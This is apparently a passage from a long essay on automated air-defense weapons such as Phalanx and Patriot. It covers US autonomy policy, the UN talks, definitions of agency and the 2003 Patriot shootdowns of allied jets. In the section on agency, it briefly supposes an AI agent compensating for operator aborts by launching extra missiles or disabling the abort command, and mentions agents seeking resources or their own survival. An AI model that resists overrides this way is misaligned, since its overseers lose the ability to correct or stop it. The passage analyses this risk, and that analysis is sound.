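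His concession covers fewer cases than defenders of automatic fire sometimes need. It supports switching to automatic when a mass attack is under way or likely, against targets that are hard to mistake for anything else. The Patriot crews in the 2003 shootdowns were not facing a mass attack. A commander who leaves a system in automatic when an attack is unlikely risks a mistake for little added protection.

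### US policy

The US military has written this exception into its rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can include judgment exercised when someone chooses the weapon's mode, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

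The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most new systems before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts human-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against time-critical or saturation attacks. Exempt systems still go through the ordinary acquisition process, testing and legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies. The exemption is wider than in the previous edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

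| What the exemption covers | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Defense of bases with people in them | Yes | Yes, even if the weapon is somewhere else on a network |
| Defense of ships and vehicles with people aboard | By weapons on board | By weapons on board or elsewhere on a network |
| Defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No | Yes |
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel, such as missiles and vehicles |

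Networked defense weakens one of the safeguards Scharre described, a supervisor close enough to reach the hardware if the software fails. For uncrewed vehicles, the 2023 wording also drops the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack, though an operator must still supervise.

The exemption does not specify how reliably the supervisor must be able to catch a mistake. Elsewhere, the directive requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained and to give those operators clear ways to deactivate the system. These requirements are sensible, but Hawley's doubts about what "adequately trained" means apply to them. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its limits do not apply to a program that defends a military network against hostile software.

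In June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the 2023 edition within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update is supposed to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The deadline passed in early September. In early December, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had met it, and the 2023 edition was still the latest publicly known.

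Supervisory control may also spread beyond local defense. Bloomberg reporters reviewed an unpublished revision of the US military's doctrine for choosing targets, which officials approved in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the document describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements may be true, since the passage is about the future. But the doctrine covers attacks as well as defense. Attackers can often choose when to act, so time pressure justifies supervisory control much less for them than for a ship's crew, whose warning time is limited by the radar horizon.

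### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although existing laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an agreement but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged the conference to start one year of negotiations on a binding protocol.

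The conference went less far, giving the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Citing the Guardian, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) that Russia dragged out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules, while more than 100 states wanted a treaty.

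Air defenses would probably remain legal under most versions of the proposed rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A system that fires only at incoming missiles would normally be restricted rather than banned. Stop Killer Robots would also ban any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control, and Bode and Watts's findings could support banning a Patriot battery in automatic mode under that test. The experts have until 2028 to make their proposal, and because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block it.

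## Whether an automated interceptor is an agent

The UN talks are about autonomy, while Drexler's proposal depends on agency. Weapons-policy definitions of autonomy, such as the Pentagon's or the one Bode and Watts quote from the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey, depend on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. They don't specify how the weapon chooses what to do.

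When a sailor switches Phalanx from manual to automatic, it becomes an autonomous weapon, but it is no more of an agent because its computer still applies the same three tests. Conversely, a program that drew up elaborate battle plans for a general to approve might have a good deal of agency but no autonomy in the weapons-policy sense.

Phalanx and Patriot can support Drexler's case only if they work without being agents in the sense he wanted to avoid. Whether they are agents depends on which of four well-known definitions is used.

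### The textbook definition

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that ...". Phalanx and Patriot both qualify, with radars for sensors and a gun or launchers for actuators. But so do many simpler machines, such as thermostats, which Roli lists alongside humans and robots in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book.

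Russell and Norvig know that the definition is broad, so they offer it as a tool for analyzing systems and warn against using it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could call a pocket calculator an agent that displays "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help us understand calculators.

The chapter also uses "autonomy" differently from weapons policy. A machine lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. The chapter compares such a machine to the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow and then goes in to check the burrow. If someone moves the caterpillar a few inches meanwhile, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but it has hardly any autonomy in the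 chapter's sense because engineers wrote all three of its tests.

### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict what a machine will do. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's parts, which is most useful when something has broken. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the machine will do what its makers designed it to do. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as rational, attributes beliefs and goals to it, and works out the best way for it to reach those goals.

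Dennett's main example was a chess computer too complicated for even its designers to predict from the program. An opponent can predict it better by assuming it will make the best move. Whether a machine counts as an intentional system therefore depends on who is trying to predict it and how. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that anything "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really has beliefs. He allowed that the strategy works modestly even for a thermostat.

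The intentional stance adds little to predictions about Phalanx. Suppose a friendly jet flies fast and straight at the ship. If the gun "wants" to protect the ship from enemies, it should hold its fire, but anyone who knows the gun's three tests can predict that it will shoot. Adding that the gun "believes" the jet is hostile would correct the first prediction, but one would have to consult the tests to know this.

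The case for treating Patriot as an intentional system is stronger. Patriot's exact classification criteria are not public, so an enemy pilot may do best to assume that the battery will do whatever protects the airfield. An engineer with access to the software would use the design stance, predicting the battery's behavior from how it was designed to work. Patriot is therefore an intentional system for the pilot but not for the engineer, on Dennett's 1971 account.

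Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter test, which he calls the *unity condition*. Attributing a goal to something is justified only if the goal connects behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many cues, and "it wants food" connects them all. Phalanx fails this test because one short procedure explains every shot. Patriot is a less clear case. It has different rules for different classes of target, but they all lead to the same action, launching an interceptor.

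### Agents and devices

Dennett leaves it to the observer to judge which stance works better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a system both as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and as an *agent*, which chooses the outputs that best serve some goal. If the two descriptions start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

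P(agent, given the behavior) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

where *G* is the probability of the observed behavior under the agent models and *D* is its probability under the device models.

The paper tests this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent models fitted its path about 940 times better than the device models. When it followed the walls, the device models fitted far better, because a short rule about turning at walls explained the whole path. The paper puts the thermostat on a "knife edge" between agent and device, since "heat the room when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

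To see how the method might treat Phalanx, suppose an observer watches the gun respond to 20 tracks. A device model that applies the three tests predicts all 20 decisions correctly. An agent model, which treats the gun as having the goal of protecting the ship from enemies, predicts 18. It fails to predict that the gun will fire at a friendly jet and ignore a slow enemy drone. If each model allows a 5 percent chance of error per decision, the device model fits better by a factor of (0.95/0.05)², or 361.

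The more general version of the method also halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. If the device description needs eight more bits to specify the speed limits, its advantage falls to 361/256, or about 1.4, so Phalanx too is close to the boundary between agent and device. Another 20 tracks with the same pattern would raise the advantage to about 500, so with enough observation Phalanx would count as a device.

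Patriot might score as more of an agent simply because its rules take longer to write down. Orseau and colleagues describe an extreme case, the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo, which played at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is very short. A neural network defending computers could look like an agent for the same reason, even if it only reacted to its inputs.

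### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock of the right size to block a pipe may look as if it is trying to stop the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions had different effects.

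In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It slips in the wrong direction 25 percent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If it heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, heading right works only 30 percent of the time. A mouse that has learned about the change will head left, and adapting its choice in this way makes it an agent.

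A thermostat fails the test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold.

Phalanx is harder to judge because it corrects its own aim. Its radar follows both the target and the outgoing shells, and the computer adjusts the gun to close the gap between them. This can compensate for wind or a worn barrel. But if a technician wired the aiming motor backward, each correction would widen the gap, and the computer would keep making the same correction. Similarly, if a faulty batch of interceptors swerved toward airliners, a Patriot battery in automatic mode would keep launching them at valid targets until a person intervened.

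Kenton and colleagues add that a thermostat counts as an agent if the process that created it is included, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, they treat the training process for most AI policies learned by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it stops adapting when training ends.

### Properties of an agent

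The definitions disagree partly because each emphasizes different properties. It is more informative to check these separately.

| Property | Thermostat | Phalanx in automatic mode | Patriot in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Of the room's temperature | Of the gun's aim | Of interceptors in flight |
| Choice among targets | None | Among tracks that pass its tests | Among threats, ranked by criteria that people set |
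| Planning horizon | None | Seconds | Up to a few minutes |
| Learning in use | None | None | None |
| Open-ended means | None; it works one switch | None; it fires one gun | None; it launches and guides interceptors |
| Stake in its own continued operation | None | None | None, but it has a rule for defending its radar |

Patriot's planning consists mostly of predicting where objects will be. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, requires an agent to have an *outcome model*, a representation of how its actions lead to outcomes. Patriot has a narrow one, because it must calculate where an interceptor can meet its target. It does not represent how a shot would affect the wider battle or the crew's willingness to leave the system in automatic mode.

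*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change as a result of their own activity, which is close to learning during use. Under this scheme, only Class III systems can be agents. Phalanx and Patriot need memory to link successive radar echoes, but people write their rules, so both appear to belong in Class II. The boundaries are not always clear, as the paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II.

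### Behavior that looks like agency

Phalanx fires until the track no longer passes the tests, though this can look like determination to destroy the target. It may keep shooting at a large piece of wreckage that continues toward the ship, even if the warhead has already exploded. If the magazine runs out while the missile is still coming, the gun has no other way to respond, whereas a sailor defending against the missile might launch decoys or warn the next ship.

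A missile seeker can also switch to a new object in flight, as one apparently did in April 2003 when a Patriot interceptor hit an American jet. Changing targets does not by itself rule out agency. In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The agent explanation easily beat the device explanation when the models allowed goals to change, but lost to it otherwise. But a single rule such as "steer toward the strongest echo in view" can explain a seeker's path both before and after the turn, so a seeker needs almost no agency to attack something that nobody approved.

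Patriot's rule for defending its own radar comes closest to self-preservation. In automatic mode, the computer can launch an interceptor at a track that the software classifies as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. Army planners want this because a battery without a radar cannot protect anything. The computer does not derive the rule from that reasoning, and it applies the rule only to tracks in the air. It does nothing to stop a soldier from cutting the power, although that would also disable the radar.

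### The dangers of stronger agency

The 2025 paper *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* recounts an early distinction by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. Their "weak" notion of agency covers systems that act autonomously, interact with other agents, respond to their surroundings and pursue goals on their own initiative. The "stronger" notion adds human-like properties such as belief and intention. Phalanx meets only part of the weak notion, because it responds quickly to its surroundings but takes no initiative.

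Kenton and colleagues mention two more specific reasons why AI safety researchers worry about agents. Goal-directed behavior can become harmful in situations the designers did not anticipate, and an agent may seek resources or its own survival because these help with many other goals. An agent can do the latter only if it can find its own means to an end. Phalanx and Patriot can't, so they don't pose this second danger, even though they are agents under the textbook definition.

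An agent and an automated interceptor respond differently to human intervention. Kenton and colleagues analyze a machine whose decisions a person may override. If the machine is an agent, it will generally account for the chance of an override when it chooses its policy. Suppose a Patriot crew aborted every third interceptor. An agent in Patriot's place that cared only about destroying targets might launch extra missiles to compensate, or try to make the abort command fail. Patriot would follow the same launch rules as before, so its crew need not worry that using the override will teach the machine to resist it.

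This is a good argument that Phalanx and Patriot are not dangerous in the way a scheming AI agent would be, but they are not therefore safe, since they can still kill the wrong people by following a fixed rule. Systems without agency can also differ in how predictable they are. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained neural network that no longer learns may not be an agent either, but its designers cannot read its rules as easily as they can read Phalanx's three tests.

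Engineers can also give an interceptor the agent-like properties it lacks, one at a time. Some newer defensive drones, for example, already search for their own targets. Whether useful tools tend to become agents is a separate dispute.

### The organization as the agent

A critic could reply that these comparisons are wrong to consider the machine alone. Phalanx does not adapt, but the crew adjusts its speed limits, engineers change its software and commanders decide when to use it. Together with the machine, these people may form an agent whose goals can shift.

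*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) supports this view, arguing that whether something has agency depends partly on where an observer draws its boundary. It borrows an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which one can treat a stick in a person's hand as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the preface to Williams and Scharre's NATO volume describes autonomy as a capability within an arrangement of organizations, policies, guidance and human control.

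The Patriot force of 2003 passes Kenton and colleagues' test if one includes its commanders. When they learned that a battery had shot down an allied aircraft, they ordered launchers onto standby. The force changed its policy because its actions were having a different effect from the one its commanders intended, while the software in each battery stayed the same.

Examining a system's parts separately can also hide the incentives of the whole. Kenton and colleagues show this with an AI system made of an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward those actions will bring. Modeling only the critic as an agent hides the system's incentive to influence the reward, which is plain when the two are modeled together. By analogy, an inspector who examined only Phalanx's computer would miss any pressure on the crew to leave the weapon in automatic mode for longer.

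But treating people and machines as one agent can also hide differences between them. When a human and a robot share a goal, Kenton and colleagues' method assigns both sets of decisions to a single agent, which the researchers consider a mistake. A Patriot operator and the computer may both serve the goal of protecting an airfield, but the operator can doubt a track, refuse an order or decide that the goal itself is wrong.

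The objection shows that limiting the machine does not limit the organization, which can widen the engagement envelope whenever its goals change. It does not show that Phalanx or Patriot has the properties that worry AI safety researchers. At present, people make those changes, which take from minutes for a ship's doctrine to years for Patriot's software, and other people can question them. If an AI system wrote the doctrine statements and revised them after every engagement, the interceptor would still be a simple device, but the whole arrangement could change its own limits faster than anyone could review the changes.

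## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three men aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

Patriot crews were not supposed to shoot at aircraft. Engineers originally designed the system to do so, but in this war commanders used it against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, Patriot had no assigned role in air defense, although batteries could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. If the software had correctly classified the two jets as aircraft, the men in them would probably have been safe even if nobody knew whose aircraft they were.

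### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of two returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. Its crew were Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* notice. The fullest public account of their deaths is the ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

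Ground crew checked the jet's IFF before the engines started, and on the way home the navigator checked that the switches were set correctly. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March (still 22 March in London, which is why British documents give the earlier date), the pilot was at about 5.5 km and had just begun his descent.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The descending jet's flight profile matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's display showed the symbol for one heading straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired, as the self-defense rules allowed, and the interceptor instantly killed both men aboard the jet.

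The missing reply contributed to two errors. Patriot's software treated the lack of a reply as one sign that a track was an anti-radiation missile, because such missiles have no transponder. The crew then had no reply to identify the track as friendly. Classification and identification are separate decisions, but both relied on the same radio, so a single fault corrupted both. The board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the misclassification and the shot.

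The transponder had most likely lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The coalition had procedures for aircraft returning without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if it knew its IFF had failed. Allied aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

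The battery's isolation may explain the missing codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. They also could not see the wider picture of the airspace, and the board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the computer fired by itself. In the board's account, the crew launched the missile. They had little information beyond the software's output, so requiring their approval did not save the Tornado.

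The board also thought that waiting would probably have helped, because the software would have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. The crew had about a minute to decide, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, puts the time at less than 10 seconds, which would have left the crew little chance to wait for the jet to turn. The two figures may measure different parts of the sequence. The British board had access to witness statements and the jet's data recorder, so its figure is probably the more reliable estimate of how long the track was on the screen.

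The classification criteria were a problem regardless of how much time the crew had. They were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. All nine enemy missiles that Patriots engaged in the war were ballistic, and the only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

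The board found that the pilot had followed the published speeds and heights, although early reports suggested he had strayed outside the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The planners who wrote those procedures hadn't considered where the Patriot batteries were and which directions they covered.

### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, the Associated Press reported, citing US Central Command. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed he was facing an enemy missile system.

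According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the battery's crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, and the system had misidentified the jet as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the controls to notice the mistake and break the lock.

This time a person made the mistaken decision to fire, and Patriot's software played no part in it. Much like the Patriot crew the night before, the pilot had a warning that something was about to attack him and very little time to find out what it was. American pilots already had reason to be wary of Patriot. The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who found that Patriot radars had locked on to more than a few allied aircraft. Their pilots released chaff to confuse the radar, maneuvered hard and called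 frantically for the airborne control planes to get the lock broken.

Patriot's self-defense rule against anti-radiation missiles led a crew to kill two allied airmen. The next day, an American jet fired a real anti-radiation missile that hit a Patriot radar.

### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s, one flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, were passing near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the shootdown, based on a summary that Central Command released 20 months later. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command center, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the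 missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command center ordered two missiles launched.

Hawley gives a different account of the final shootdown. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so crews left the computers in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command center, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them to fire. He either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

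The safeguard failed because of the order in which the conditions for firing were met. Normally no hold is in force, so a battery in automatic mode fires as soon as a track meets the criteria. On 2 April, the track already met them and only the standby setting prevented a launch, so the battery fired when the director removed that setting.

Turning the key of an Aegis ship's Fire Inhibit Switch can release a shot in the same way, but the officer in the simulator knew what the key would do, and the crew that had written the doctrine was in the same room. Patriot's modes were set at the batteries, while the battalion gave the order to make the launchers ready. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic before that order was carried out would have restored a human check before firing, but it would have taken seconds that the crews might not have had against a real ballistic missile.

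There was no missile for the PAC-3 interceptor to hit, so the launch alone need not have killed anyone. But when the interceptor turned on its own radar for the final approach, it detected White's jet and homed in on it. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

In both accounts the fatal order came from the command center, but Central Command describes it as an order to launch and Hawley as an order to prepare. The accounts also differ on what the batteries detected. Central Command's summary says they detected a real jet and misidentified it as a missile, while Hawley's 2017 account says they showed a missile track that corresponded to no real object. His own 2007 report, however, describes the jet as misclassified. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that, according to the investigation, soldiers had violated standard launch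 procedures, but the public summary gave no details. Such a violation could fit a launch that the director never intended.

Hawley read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people at Fort Bliss, so his account of the standby order deserves considerable weight, even though he published it 14 years later. The full reports were classified, and the public record doesn't show which account is correct.

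The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than the operators thought. Suppose each battery mistakes a harmless object for a missile once in 1,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in a million cases. But if the same interference or unusual flight path fools both, they may be wrong together almost once in 1,000 cases, and the second report adds almost nothing. An IFF reply, or a report from a control plane that was following the jet, would have been a different kind of evidence.

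### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

Patriot performed well in its assigned role. All nine intercepts succeeded, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, though the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles. Patriots shot down none of the cruise missiles. Of the 14 missiles they did not engage, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army did not officially explain why Patriots did not engage the other nine, though at least three may have been heading where they could do no harm.

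Patriot's record against friendly aircraft looks good when measured against sorties but terrible when measured against engagements. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition sorties (a sortie is a single flight by one aircraft), or about one per 20,500. But Patriot units engaged only 11 targets, nine enemy missiles and two friendly jets, so 18 percent of their engagements were mistakes.

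Both figures are correct. Let *e* be the chance that a friendly sortie ends in a mistaken engagement, *A* the number of friendly sorties and *M* the number of enemy missiles engaged. The expected number of friendly aircraft hit is *eA*, and the share of engagements that are mistakes is

*eA* / (*eA* + *M*)

With *e* fixed at 1 in 20,500, the share can take almost any value, depending on what is in the sky. The first row of the table below describes the war, and the other rows are invented examples.

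| Situation | Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft hit | Share of engagements that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| The same war with an error rate ten times lower | 41,000 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| A heavy missile attack with little flying | 500 | 300 | 0.02 | 0.008% |
| Heavy flying with no enemy missiles | 41,000 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

In the heavy missile attack, fewer than one engagement in 10,000 would be a mistake, even with the same software and crews as in 2003. If the confusion of the attack made mistakes 100 times as common, they would still be less than 1 percent of engagements. With no enemy missiles, every engagement would be a mistake, no matter how few there were.

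The number of friendly aircraft lost depends on how many are flying, not on how many missiles the enemy fires. In a heavy attack, the error rate is tolerable because automatic fire saves many lives by stopping missiles and few friendly aircraft are there to be hit. In Iraq, there were few missiles to stop and many friendly aircraft that could be hit. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1, and judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

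Two events are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If the shootdowns happened at random, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one per 170,000 sorties to one per 5,700. The rate while Patriots were firing was probably higher than one per 20,500, because they launched nothing after 2 April. If the sorties were spread evenly over the 30 days that the Defense Science Board counts, fewer than half had taken place by then, and the rate up to that point was closer to one per 10,000. Many sorties probably never came near a Patriot, while others passed several. The board estimated that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen somewhere.

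### Competing explanations

In their public summaries of the Tornado shootdown, the American and British governments each emphasized the other country's equipment. Central Command said that the British transponder's failure had caused the Patriot to misidentify the jet, and it found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day, the British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the American battery's misidentification of the jet, though he added that no single cause was to blame. The two accounts are compatible, since the transponder failed and the Patriot's criteria were broad enough for that failure to result in a shootdown.

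A good deal of evidence suggests that the machine was at fault. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, said that the crew saw incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labeled as ballistic missiles (quoted in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?*, 2004). The Army also had warning of the problem. Near misses were reported in the 1991 Gulf War, and Patriots targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and again, in simulation, in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's director of operational testing, blamed the software. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, replied that the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot.

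Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had challenged the Army's claims about Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, proposed an explanation for the false tracks. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol considers two similar radars tracking the same jet. The second radar's pulse also bounces off the jet, and some of it reaches the first radar. If that echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the first radar's own, the delay corresponds to 30 km of travel. The computer is programmed to treat the delay as a round trip, so it halves this distance and places a second object 15 km beyond the jet.

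The false object appears in the same direction as the jet but farther away, and therefore higher. If the jet is 20 km away and 6 km up, the false object appears 35 km away and about 10.5 km up. It moves as the jet moves, but with a different apparent speed and path. Postol found that for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, it would look like a descending short-range ballistic missile.

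This could explain why a missile track appeared near White's jet and why two neighboring batteries agreed, since each radar might have contributed to the false track on the other's screen. It fits Hawley's account, and according to the Army's own history of the campaign, interference between electronic systems could have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. But the theory is unconfirmed, as Postol's title indicates. Many other transmitters were operating nearby, and nobody has publicly shown that a second Patriot radar was the source. The theory also adds little to the explanation of the Tornado shootdown, because the real jet's flight profile was enough to meet the criteria.

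Postol also asked why the interceptors had reached the jets. He argued that they should have searched a limited area around the expected target, but they made large course changes. If he is right, the seeker had a separate fault, and a tighter search area might have saved White even after the mistaken launch.

The Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment, and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries and at battalion headquarters. For 12 years it had trained the officers in charge of engagements mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air had declined. The Army's history of the campaign suggested putting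 more senior officers in charge of batteries.

Hawley's 2007 report connects the software problems with the training problems. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that operators would catch these mistakes but never tested whether they could, and it did not tell their trainers about the problem. It taught operators to trust the system without question. Hawley therefore puts most of the responsibility on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias. Central Command later decided that no disciplinary action was called for.

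McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In her view, accidents can happen even when every component works, because the components interact in unsafe ways, and they often happen when a person's or computer's understanding of a process no longer matches the process itself. Both crews followed their procedures. The Tornado crew believed they were returning along an approved route with a working transponder, while the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them.

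This describes the Tornado shootdown well, since the transponder was the only component that clearly broke. But a list of interacting causes can make them seem equally important, even though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The British board said that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. It made weaker claims about two other factors, saying that waiting would probably have led to a reclassification and that better communications would have made recognition more likely.

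### What changed afterwards

The first changes came during the war. After White's death, the Air Force required batteries to get specific permission before firing, even in self-defense. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, a blog post based on Lambeth's work, commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The need for permission largely ended Patriot's role in the fighting, but the restriction did no harm because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

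The British changes dealt with unnoticed IFF failures. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, which had performed very poorly. The same thing had happened in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever put enough effort into fixing it. According to the Army briefing, one cause was that queries had overloaded aircraft transponders, so querying an aircraft from more radars could make a reply less likely. The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect a jet even if its transponder failed.

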